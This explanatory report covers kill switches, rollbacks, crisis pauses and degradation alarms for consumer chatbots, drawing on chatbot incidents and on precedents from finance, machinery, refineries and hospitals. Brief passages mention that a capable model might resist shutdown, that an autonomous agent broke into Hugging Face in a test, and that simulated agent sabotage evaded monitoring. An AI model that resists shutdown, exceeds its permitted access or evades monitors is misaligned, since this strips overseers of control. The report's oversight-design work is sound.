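# Kill switches and degradation alarms for consumer AI chatbots

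## What kill switches and degradation alarms do

A kill switch for an AI chatbot is a prepared mechanism that quickly stops the service, or a defined part of it, without new engineering work. A degradation alarm is an automatic alert, sent to staff or directly to a switch, that goes off when a monitored measure of the chatbot's behaviour crosses a threshold. Degradation means a measurable worsening of safety or quality, either compared with the chatbot's own earlier behaviour or within one long conversation. A company that runs a public chatbot needs both tools, because without an alarm staff may not know there is a reason to use the switch, and without a switch they must write code before they can stop a fault they have noticed. A fault can affect many people, since ChatGPT alone had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

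Industry has long used kill switches. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process once conditions become hazardous. Kill switches for AI became a political issue in 2026. In June the US government forced Anthropic to turn off its Claude Fable and Mythos models, according to NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*. In July OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal test, an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which was still in committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites polling in which,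 by the autumn, six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

Most of that argument concerns catastrophe, but companies have reversed changes to their chatbots over much smaller faults, such as when one model flattered its users and another put Thai characters in English answers. Researchers don't yet know whether a capable model might resist a shutdown. That question mainly concerns autonomous agents and matters much less for a hosted chatbot, which runs only on servers that a company controls.

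### How a chatbot reaches its users

When someone sends a message, the app passes it to the company's servers. Software there adds the earlier conversation and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the company writes and users do not normally see. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quoted one that included the line "you adapt to the user's tone and preference". Feature settings also shape the request, such as how long the model reasons before it answers and whether it uses memories of earlier chats.

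The request then goes to a copy of the trained model. A model consists of its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the mathematical parameters that let it process inputs and generate outputs. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, picks one, and repeats until the reply is complete. Many companies also run classifiers, programs that sort messages or conversations into categories such as "possible suicide risk", usually with a score. A classifier can block a message before it reaches the model or a reply before it reaches the user.

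Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how the company serves its Claude models on three families of chip, through its own interface and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Each model is too large for one chip, so Anthropic splits it across tens of chips or more, and routing software assigns each request to a group of servers. In August 2025 that software began sending some requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a user's request went to a wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. Some people therefore got worse replies for days while others using the same product saw nothing unusual.

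A chatbot can also get worse without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding assistant in the spring of 2026 to three changes outside the model. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort. A caching bug then erased the model's earlier reasoning at every turn of some sessions, which made it forgetful. A new line in the system prompt also capped the length of answers, which lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%, and Anthropic removed it four days after shipping it. Restoring an older model would not have fixed any of these problems.

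### No single plug, but many places to stop

People who work on the problem disagree about how hard it is to stop an AI system, partly because they have different systems in mind. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* presents the sceptical case that strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no one plug to pull. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes a September 2026 interview with Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who considers a worldwide shutdown almost impossible but a local one trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." A consumer chatbot is among the easier systems to stop, since the company knows where its servers are and controls most of them, or rents them from someone who does.

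Cutting the power is a poor remedy because it also takes the service away from everyone it was working for. A company wants to be able to choose a switch's scope, or how much it stops: one reply, a conversation, an account, a feature, a model, a region or the whole service. Feldgoise and colleagues say that a broader intervention is likely to do more collateral damage. They add that the party with technical control over a point of intervention may not be the developer. Anthropic, for example, deployed the fix for its routing error on 4 September and finished the rollout on its own platforms and Google's by 16 September, when the rollout on Amazon's was still under way.

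The available stops also differ in speed. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, or so eager to please that it validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) recounts that staff edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the damage. On Monday they began a rollback (a return to an earlier version of the model or its settings), which took about 24 hours. The earlier model served as the fallback, which is what users get while something is switched off. A fallback can also be a fixed message or a human being.

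Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School, whom Hall also interviewed, prefers to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. In his view, the equipment is the smaller part of the problem, and companies that have not decided in advance how they will respond have "no prayer". That seems right for chatbots, because nearly every stop is technically possible and the hard part is knowing which one to use.

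### Models that nobody can recall

All of this depends on the company keeping the model's weights private. Some developers publish them, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own machines. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The company could withdraw its sycophantic update of GPT-4o, but it can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because nothing reliably prevents people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

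Some partial measures are available once a model's weights are public. Hosting sites can delete the model, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a significant barrier to casual malicious users but does not stop a determined person from finding a copy elsewhere. A developer can publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the fix works only where others choose to install it. The paper adds that a developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, but one who keeps them closed can still release them later. Safety classifiers released alongside the weights do not constrain users who choose to leave them out.

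In practice, whoever runs a consumer chatbot's servers controls its off switch. A company that builds a companion app on a downloaded model can stop the app in all the ways described above, but the model's developer cannot.

### A bad update, from first sign to restart

Two kinds of emergency call for kill switches and degradation alarms. In a service-wide failure, an update or a fault makes the chatbot worse for many people at once. In a user crisis, one person is in danger during a conversation, and the chatbot's behavior may not have changed.

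Consider a hypothetical service-wide failure. On a Tuesday morning, a company releases an updated model to 5% of its users. The model did well in pre-release tests, although two testers said it seemed a little too agreeable. That afternoon, four people complain that the chatbot praised them or a relative for giving up prescribed medicine, but four complaints among many thousands of messages prove very little.

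The company also has an alarm. Every night a program sends 500 prepared questions to each live version of the chatbot, and a classifier counts the replies that endorse a harmful plan. About 2% of the old version's replies do, and the alarm threshold is 4%. On Tuesday night the rate for the new version is 6%, so the system pages the engineer on duty.

Before deciding what to do, she runs the questions again on both versions. The old one still scores 2% and the new one 6%, so the fault is probably real and caused by the update. Company rules let the duty engineer reverse an update without asking anyone, but closing the whole service would need an executive's consent. Forty minutes after being paged, she returns the 5% of users on the new version to the old one, and nobody loses access. Restarting the rollout takes longer. The team looks for the cause, adds the 500 questions to its pre-release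 tests, and then offers a repaired update to 1% of users while watching the same score.

Each step depends on work the company did earlier. Someone chose to measure how often the chatbot endorsed harmful plans and set the threshold at 4%. Engineers built and rehearsed the rollback, managers wrote down who could order it, and the team agreed on what evidence would show that the repaired version was safe to release.

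OpenAI and Anthropic have both had gaps at these points. Before OpenAI's April 2025 update, some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company launched anyway, because trial users liked the new version and it had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Staff became sure that something was wrong only over the weekend after launch. Anthropic received complaints from early August 2025 but could not distinguish them from the usual complaints, and it opened its investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations did not detect the problems users described, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

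### A user in danger, from first sign to restart

The second invented case begins late on a Sunday. A man who normally asks the chatbot for recipes has been writing for two hours about losing his job. Every average the company monitors is normal. The first sign is a change in his messages, when he writes that his family would be better off without him and, some minutes later, that he will not be here tomorrow.

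A classifier that reads the whole conversation, not just the latest message, raises its score for possible suicide risk until the score crosses the threshold. There is no time to page an engineer and compare versions, so the company must have set a rule in advance for what the software does at that score and when a trained person joins in. Here the rule triggers a crisis pause, a temporary halt to a chatbot's replies to a user who appears likely to harm themselves or others. The user instead receives a short message with a crisis line number and an offer to connect them to a person immediately.

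Whether pausing the chat is the best response is harder to judge than anything the duty engineer had to decide. The pause ends a conversation that may have been going wrong, but the man may have been drafting a scene for a novel. It may also cut off the only exchange he is having that night, and a fixed message can feel like a rejection. The company must also decide whether the chat resumes when he asks, after a set time, or only once a person has reviewed it, and whether the chatbot should then mention what happened.

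A rollback would not have helped him, because no update caused his distress. But the two emergencies can overlap. The sycophantic version of ChatGPT reinforced negative emotions in a very large number of users, and OpenAI later acknowledged that people were using it for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. A service-wide failure like this can first appear as a rise in user crises, which is a reason to count them.

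### False alarms, missed alarms and unnecessary stops

A false alarm is one raised when nothing is wrong. A missed alarm is a real problem that raises no alarm, or raises one too late. Anthropic was slow to detect its bugs in August, so that counts as a missed alarm even though the company eventually found them. An unnecessary stop is a shutdown, pause or restriction that the facts did not justify. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary stop only if the duty engineer or an automatic switch acts on it. If the engineer checks the alarm and dismisses it, the company loses a few minutes of her time. A correct alarm can also lead to an unnecessary stop, if the company closes the whole service over a fault that affects 5% of its users.

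With a given measure, a more sensitive threshold means fewer missed faults but more false alarms. In the invented company's nightly test, a healthy version with a true rate of 2% will score above 4% by chance about once in two years. With the threshold at 2.5%, the engineer would get a false alarm roughly one night in five and would probably start ignoring them. At 8%, she would get almost no false alarms, but the test would miss the faulty update, with its true rate of 6%, on about 97 nights in 100. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better measure or more questions.

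The right balance between false alarms and missed alarms depends on how much harm each does. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose to err towards stopping its own AI agents. According to Axios, responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Missed alarms are a serious concern with agents. When Anthropic tested its monitoring for sabotage by AI agents ten times on 40 simulated attacks, 20 attacks escaped in all ten runs and only eight were caught in all ten. The case for a quick stop is often stronger for a chatbot update, because a rollback leaves people with a working product. In September 2025 Anthropic reversed a change on Sonnet 4 although its engineers could not reproduce the suspected bug there. The reversal may have been unnecessary, but it did users little harm. A crisis pause is different because a mistake may harm the person in distress.

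Companies weighing these errors have a reason to keep the system running. Shutting it down hurts their operations and competitive position, Vermeer told Hall, and "the incentives are just not aligned" to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial.

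## Emergency stops and alarms in other industries

Failing to stop a system can cost its owner far more than stopping it. On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a faulty trading program ran for about 45 minutes and the firm had no prepared way to halt it. Stock markets, factories, refineries and hospitals have decades of experience with stops and alarms, including some that made matters worse. Much of this experience applies to chatbots, but rarely without changes.

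### Knight Capital's missing switch

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, an order router, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, explains how the router failed. Knight accepted the regulator's order without admitting or denying the findings.

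In the last days of July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the software flag that had once turned Power Peg on. Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. When flagged customer orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, the server kept sending orders to the exchanges long after it had filled the customers' orders, turning 212 of them into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

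Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The screen was also not connected to the router, so exceeding the limit did not stop trading.

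Knight's engineers had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and they searched for the cause while it kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This rollback made the problem worse because the old code on those servers then began responding to the flag too. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by going back to an older model, which may behave badly with a system prompt or memory feature that engineers have since rewritten for its successor. The company therefore needs to test the old model with the current version of everything around it.

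US rules already required better controls. The SEC's market-access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look erroneous or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. In its initial review, Knight listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

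Knight Capital bore most of the losses from its own failure and still had no kill switch, so weak incentives cannot be the only reason that companies neglect kill switches. A chatbot company has less incentive to install one, since much of the harm from bad replies falls on users.

The most useful precedent here is a limit that triggers the stop automatically, without waiting for someone to notice a problem. It works best where the company can count the fault exactly. Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it. A chatbot company can count empty replies or replies in the wrong alphabet almost as precisely, and could let software reverse an update that produces too many of them. It can only estimate flattery and bad advice from classifiers and test questions, so there is a stronger case for having an engineer check before anything stops.

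### Circuit breakers and the magnet effect

Stock exchanges also have market-wide circuit breakers, which halt trading in all shares when an index falls by a set amount. The halt gives traders time to take in news and look for buyers. US exchanges introduced breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% breaker tripped on four days in March 2020, but the index did not fall 13% on any of them.

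China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Both times, the fall deepened from 5% to 7% within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker on the evening of 7 January and said it had produced a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so help to cause it.

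Someone who needs to sell today sees the index down 4% and knows that the market will shut at 5%. Waiting could leave them unable to sell, so it makes sense to sell now, and when many people do the same they push the index to the threshold. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) sets out a formal version of this argument. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which the breaker itself makes a large fall more likely.

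Studies of real markets disagree. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated towards their daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence of the same towards the lower one. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction instead of a long halt. Both studies concern limits on single stocks. An industry working group reviewed the market-wide halts of March 2020 in the US and found no significant magnet effect. China's experience is weaker evidence for the effect than it looks, because a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire that week and the currency was weakening, so prices might have fallen as far without a breaker. The effect probably depends on the design. China's two thresholds were only two percentage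 points apart, which gave anyone still holding shares after the first halt a strong reason to sell immediately.

A magnet effect requires people who can see the threshold approaching and gain by acting first. Chatbot users can't normally see a company's quality measures, so they have no reason to rush. But they can learn which phrases trigger a crisis pause, and someone who wants to keep talking may avoid those phrases. This would move the measure away from the threshold and cause missed alarms.

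The timed restart is also poorly suited to chatbots. A 15-minute halt may calm a market by giving traders time to think, but it would not fix a faulty model.

### What an emergency stop has to do

A machine's emergency stop has to work for someone who is frightened and in a hurry. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard ISO 13850, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger it. The stop must be available at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, without disabling protections such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. The machine must stay stopped until someone resets the button by hand, and the reset must not restart it.

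The rules on resetting emergency stops suit chatbots well. Clearing an alarm and returning the model to users should be separate decisions, because the stop has failed if engineers withdraw a model on Tuesday and an automatic release process puts it back on Wednesday.

ISO also requires emergency stops to be designed so that the person pressing the button does not have to consider the consequences. The machine's designers consider them beforehand, when they decide how much of the machinery each button controls and make sure that a stop creates no new hazard. Advice on AI systems tends to leave more decisions to the person in charge. Feldgoise and colleagues want whoever orders a shutdown to identify the incident's source and find the least disruptive measure that will halt it. That's sensible, but a company can do much of this work in advance, so that its duty engineer has a few narrow stops,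 such as reversing a partial rollout, that are safe to use on suspicion alone.

A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways to stop a machine. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, since a machine with live power could start moving again. Even so, some parts may need to keep running. ISO gives the example of a magnetic chuck, which grips metal with a magnet and could release the piece if it lost power.

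A category 0 stop would cut off every chatbot reply mid-sentence. In a category 1 stop, the software would finish or replace the current reply, tell the user what was happening and then close the session. Category 1 seems the better default for a service-wide failure unless the replies themselves are dangerous. A crisis pause is closer to category 2, because the model stops replying but the conversation stays open. Machinery engineers do not accept category 2 in an emergency because the machine could restart by accident. That risk matters less here, since the user may need the open connection more than protection from an accidental restart.

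The standard also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Experience with machinery can't show whether a crisis pause reduces the risk to the user.

### Independent protection and two-out-of-three voting

Process plants also have automatic stops. For example, a protection system can shut a valve if the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit. *Control systems*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises plants to keep such protection sufficiently independent of the controls that run the plant. Otherwise a single fault could both cause a dangerous condition and disable the protection against it. This independence applies to power supplies, cable routes and maintenance procedures as well as software.

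A chatbot's off switch needs the same separation. If engineers use one configuration service both to change models and to stop them, an outage of that service can leave them unable to withdraw a faulty model. A company also should not rely on a chatbot to grade its own replies, because a model that has become too agreeable may give high grades to agreeable answers.

HSE also recommends equipment that moves to its safe position when it loses power or signal, such as a spring-closed valve. A chatbot designed this way would stop replying whenever its safety classifier went offline. That choice is harder than it is for a valve, because every classifier outage would also cut off users. A company might instead switch to a more cautious fallback model.

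Because sensors can fail, plants often install three and stop only when at least two detect a hazard. If each sensor independently misses 5% of real hazards and gives a false reading on 2% of days, the chance that exactly two sensors miss a hazard is 3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.7125%. Adding the 0.0125% chance that all three miss it, the system misses about 0.73% of hazards. By the same calculation, it stops the plant falsely on about 0.12% of days, assuming that two false readings on the same day are enough to trip it.

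| Rule for stopping | Real hazards missed | Days with a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5% | 2% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.25% | 3.96% |
| Both of two sensors | 9.75% | 0.04% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.73% | 0.12% |

With two sensors, the plant's designers can reduce either needless stops or failures to stop, but the other error becomes more common. Using three sensors and stopping the plant only when at least two signal danger reduces both. A single sensor would stop this plant needlessly about once every 50 days, compared with about once every 845 days for the three-sensor system.

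If each sensor errs independently with probability p, a two-out-of-three vote errs with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is lower than p when p is below one half, but higher when p is above one half. For example, three classifiers that each miss 60% of users in crisis would miss about 65% if two had to agree.

The arithmetic also depends on the sensors failing for separate reasons. If one percentage point of each sensor's 5% miss rate comes from a cause that affects all three at once, the vote misses 1.5% of hazards, twice as many as before. If four of the five points have a shared cause, it misses 4%, barely better than one sensor. Chatbot classifiers are likely to be closer to the second case when engineers have trained them on similar data, since slang that causes errors in one will probably cause errors in the others. A vote between a nightly set of test questions, user complaints and a classifier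 on live conversations should have fewer shared failures. But these sources respond at different speeds, and a company that waits for two of them to signal a problem may lose days.

HSE assumes in its guidance that an operator in a well-designed system will typically fail to act correctly on one demand in ten, or at best one in a hundred where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms and training. If a typical operator must act on the two-out-of-three vote, the whole arrangement misses 10.7% of hazards. With a single sensor it would miss 14.5%, so tripling the sensors brings only a modest gain. A company that relies on a duty engineer to reverse a bad update may benefit more from improving the engineer's instructions than from buying another classifier. It could also let software carry out the stops that do little harm when mistaken.

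HSE adds that valves and other equipment that carry out a stop are often less reliable than the sensors or the logic. Plants therefore regularly test the whole chain, from sensor to valve.

### Milford Haven and the limits on alarm rates

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve had closed, but the control room's screens showed it as open, and operators kept pumping flammable liquid into a vessel that could not empty. About five hours after the disruption began, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms throughout, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* HSE's investigation found that two operators received 275 alarms between them in the last 11 minutes before the explosion.

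The two operators at Milford Haven could not have dealt with 275 alarms. In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) cite an earlier analysis of video recordings in which operators handling simulated emergencies took an average of about 49 seconds to respond to an alarm. Since nobody can work at full speed all the time, Reising and Montgomery concluded that an operator needs about a minute for each alarm. At that pace, the alarms at Milford Haven represented more than four and a half hours of work, and the operators had 22 minutes between them.

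EEMUA 191, a guide published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), recommends that an operator receive on average less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. EEMUA judged that operators would very likely stop using the system if they received more than 100 alarms in those ten minutes. A slide in ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021) lists nearly identical targets for the guide's third edition and for the international standard IEC 62682. The American standard ISA-18.2 is similar. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, which draws its definitions from ISA-18.2 and EEMUA's guide, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an "alarm flood". The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

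The target for normal running is achievable. Reising and Montgomery measured 37 operator consoles, mostly in North American refineries and petrochemical plants, and about a third met it. The target for upsets was much harder to meet. Only two consoles came close, and they may have had no serious upset during the study. Twenty-four had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. The companies tended to submit data from their better consoles, so the industry was probably doing worse overall. The study is two decades old, and the limits are less well supported than their wide adoption suggests. *Alarm management by numbers*, from Emerson, a company that sells control systems, says they still need validation through research on human performance.

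A chatbot company should estimate how long each kind of alarm takes to handle and limit the total time, rather than copy the numbers used in other industries. A refinery operator may deal with an alarm in a minute by adjusting a valve, but the engineer in the invented case needed 40 minutes to compare two versions of a model and reverse the update. At one alarm every ten minutes, she would fall behind within the hour.

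Alarm floods are a danger for chatbots too. If a company tracks six measures in each of ten languages on three platforms, one bad update could set off 180 alarms at once. HSE recommends grouping related alarms, showing which came first, and hiding a lower-level warning once a more serious one for the same fault has gone off. It also says every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. By that standard, a message that requires no action belongs in a log. Knight's 97 emails did require action, but nobody had set them up as alarms.

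### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Intensive care monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a limit, and also when a sensor slips or an electrode dries out. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, cites an estimate that 85% to 99% of alarm signals need no clinical intervention. Staff who hear hundreds of alarms a day become desensitised, known as alarm fatigue, and may turn alarms down or off.

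A Joint Commission alert describes a 60-year-old man with a head injury who died in intensive care in 2010. His monitor signalled a racing heart and falling oxygen, but staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm indicated he had stopped breathing. The Commission had received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 ended in death. In 36 of the 98, someone had inappropriately switched an alarm off, and in 30 the alarm system was absent or inadequate. Hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the figures don't show how often alarm failures kill patients.

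Later measurements also found that most alarms were unhelpful. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm for 461 intensive care patients. Trained nurses then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* cites several studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable, meaning that someone was expected to intervene. The two figures measure different things, because an accurate alarm may need no action, as when a brief dip in oxygen corrects itself.

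Intensive care units also have far more alarms than is considered acceptable in process plants. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites an average of 150 to 400 per patient per day. Even 150 a day is more than one every ten minutes, and a nurse may have several patients.

It's less clear whether the number of alarms or the share of useless ones does more damage. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton tested how well people detected important alarms when these made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total and arrived one, four or eight seconds apart. The pace affected detection but the share did not. All three shares were low, so the experiment can't show how people behave when half of their alarms matter. It does suggest that a company whose staff review flagged conversations should worry about how fast those conversations reach them as well as how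 accurate the classifier is.

Hospitals have reduced alarms considerably, but there is little evidence that this helps patients. *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes a Boston ward that removed repetitive low-level heart-rate warnings and made the remaining alarms sound until a nurse responded. Audible alarms fell by 89%, with no rise in adverse events. The study compared one ward before and after the change and was too small to rule out a rise in rare disasters. Many hospitals simply widen the limits that set off an alarm. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* objects that this makes monitors less sensitive to changes in the patient and is done without follow-up data on safety.

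Randomised trials are rarer. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2018) reports one from a children's hospital, where staff on some units used their daily safety meeting to review the patients with the most alarms and adjust their monitors. Alarms fell for the children they discussed, but the staff discussed too few children to change the unit's overall alarm rate.

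Suicide-risk alarms on social media and in schools raise the same problem of staff attention, as would a chatbot's crisis classifier. Some hospital remedies have no equivalent in these settings. A nurse can replace a dried-out electrode or glance at the patient to see whether an alarm is real, but a person reviewing a flagged conversation has only the text, which may be fiction. Adjusting alarm limits for each patient is easier to copy, since a classifier could use a user's earlier conversations. The company would then have to keep and analyse people's most private messages.

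## Choosing the signals that show a chatbot is getting worse

A company can collect the fastest signals without anyone reading private messages, but these signals reveal little about what the chatbot is telling people. More informative signals take longer, and most of them expose users' conversations to staff or software. The company therefore needs several signals, and needs to know which faults each one will miss.

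### Logs, classifiers and test questions

Server logs record failed requests, slow replies and empty answers within seconds, so companies can fix this kind of fault quickly. On its status page, OpenAI reported errors in its coding agent, Codex, and gave the all-clear 34 minutes later (*Codex Github Issues*, 2026). Routing logs record which server handled each request. They can reveal an error like Anthropic's if someone compares the length of each request with the type of server that received it. Neither log needs to contain message text, so the risk to privacy is small. But these logs don't show when a server returns a quick, fluent answer that is bad.

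Classifiers can score live replies within minutes, and the company can track what share they flag. Sometimes a simple word count is enough. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how ChatGPT's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, a change too gradual to show up as a falling test score. After users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, staff counted words in its replies and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch of GPT-5.1. They later split the count by setting and found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times the rate elsewhere. Its training had rewarded creature metaphors. An average across the whole service dilutes a fault like this, so the company needs to break down each rate by feature, model version, language and type of server.

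Rare dangers are much harder to track. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of all others. It will flag about 1.04% of messages. If the number of genuine cases doubles, that share will rise only to 1.09%, and a news story or a new slang phrase could easily cause as large a rise. This signal also reduces users' privacy, because software has to scan every message even if no employee reads it.

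Fixed test questions avoid both problems. The company sends the same questions to the live system every few hours or every night, so a change in the score can't come from a change in the users, and the test doesn't use anyone's messages. But the questions cover only the failures that someone thought of, and they easily miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's software was misrouting 0.8% of requests, about four questions in a run of 500 would have gone to the wrong servers, and even if all four replies were bad, the score would have changed by less than one percentage point. Sending the full set to each group of servers separately works better.

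Test scores are also a poor measure of how many people a fault is harming. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the company built its mental health tests from cases its models were handling badly, so their error rates do not represent those in ordinary traffic.

To learn what ordinary traffic looks like, someone has to grade a sample of real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) did this with 20,000 conversations from a mental health chatbot, to check whether test sets had estimated the risk fairly. Grading takes days or weeks and is the most intrusive signal. It is also inexact, because graders often disagree. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), annotators placed the start of the risk at the same turn in only 61.3% of the conversations where at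 least two of them saw a risk.

Rarity is a problem here too, because at OpenAI's estimated rate, a random sample of 20,000 messages would contain about ten with signs of suicidal thinking. Reviewers can find more by sampling from conversations that a classifier has flagged, but then they will never see what the classifier missed. A sensible sample therefore includes both randomly chosen and flagged conversations.

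### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's routing error was one of three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025, and it lasted a month. It began on 5 August and grew on 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent more of them to the wrong servers. Even in the worst hour, most requests to the affected model were routed correctly, yet Anthropic found that about 30% of people using its coding assistant, Claude Code, had at least one message misrouted. Heavy users are more likely to encounter a rare fault. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The error was much rarer for customers who reached the model through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

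The second fault began on 25 August, when engineers misconfigured servers that ran on Google's TPU chips. The models occasionally gave a high probability to words that did not belong, which put Thai characters into English answers and obvious errors into code. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

In the same week, new code for choosing words exposed a bug in the compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. To save time, the servers used an approximate search for the most probable next words, and the bug sometimes made that search return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. Whether the bug appeared depended on how many requests a chip was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next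 time. Anthropic reversed the change on its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September and on Opus 3 on 12 September.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, checked replies by hand and released changes to small groups first. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately link them to that day's load balancing change. Privacy rules also slowed engineers by limiting their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, the reports looked like random variation.

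Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. The character test takes little compute and would probably have exposed the second fault within hours. The compiler bug would have been difficult to catch with any of the signals above.

### What users notice first

Complaints about declining quality are a poor alarm on their own. Willison remarked on the August fault in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* because such complaints so often turn out to be unfounded. Yet users have repeatedly noticed real faults before the company's own tests detected them.

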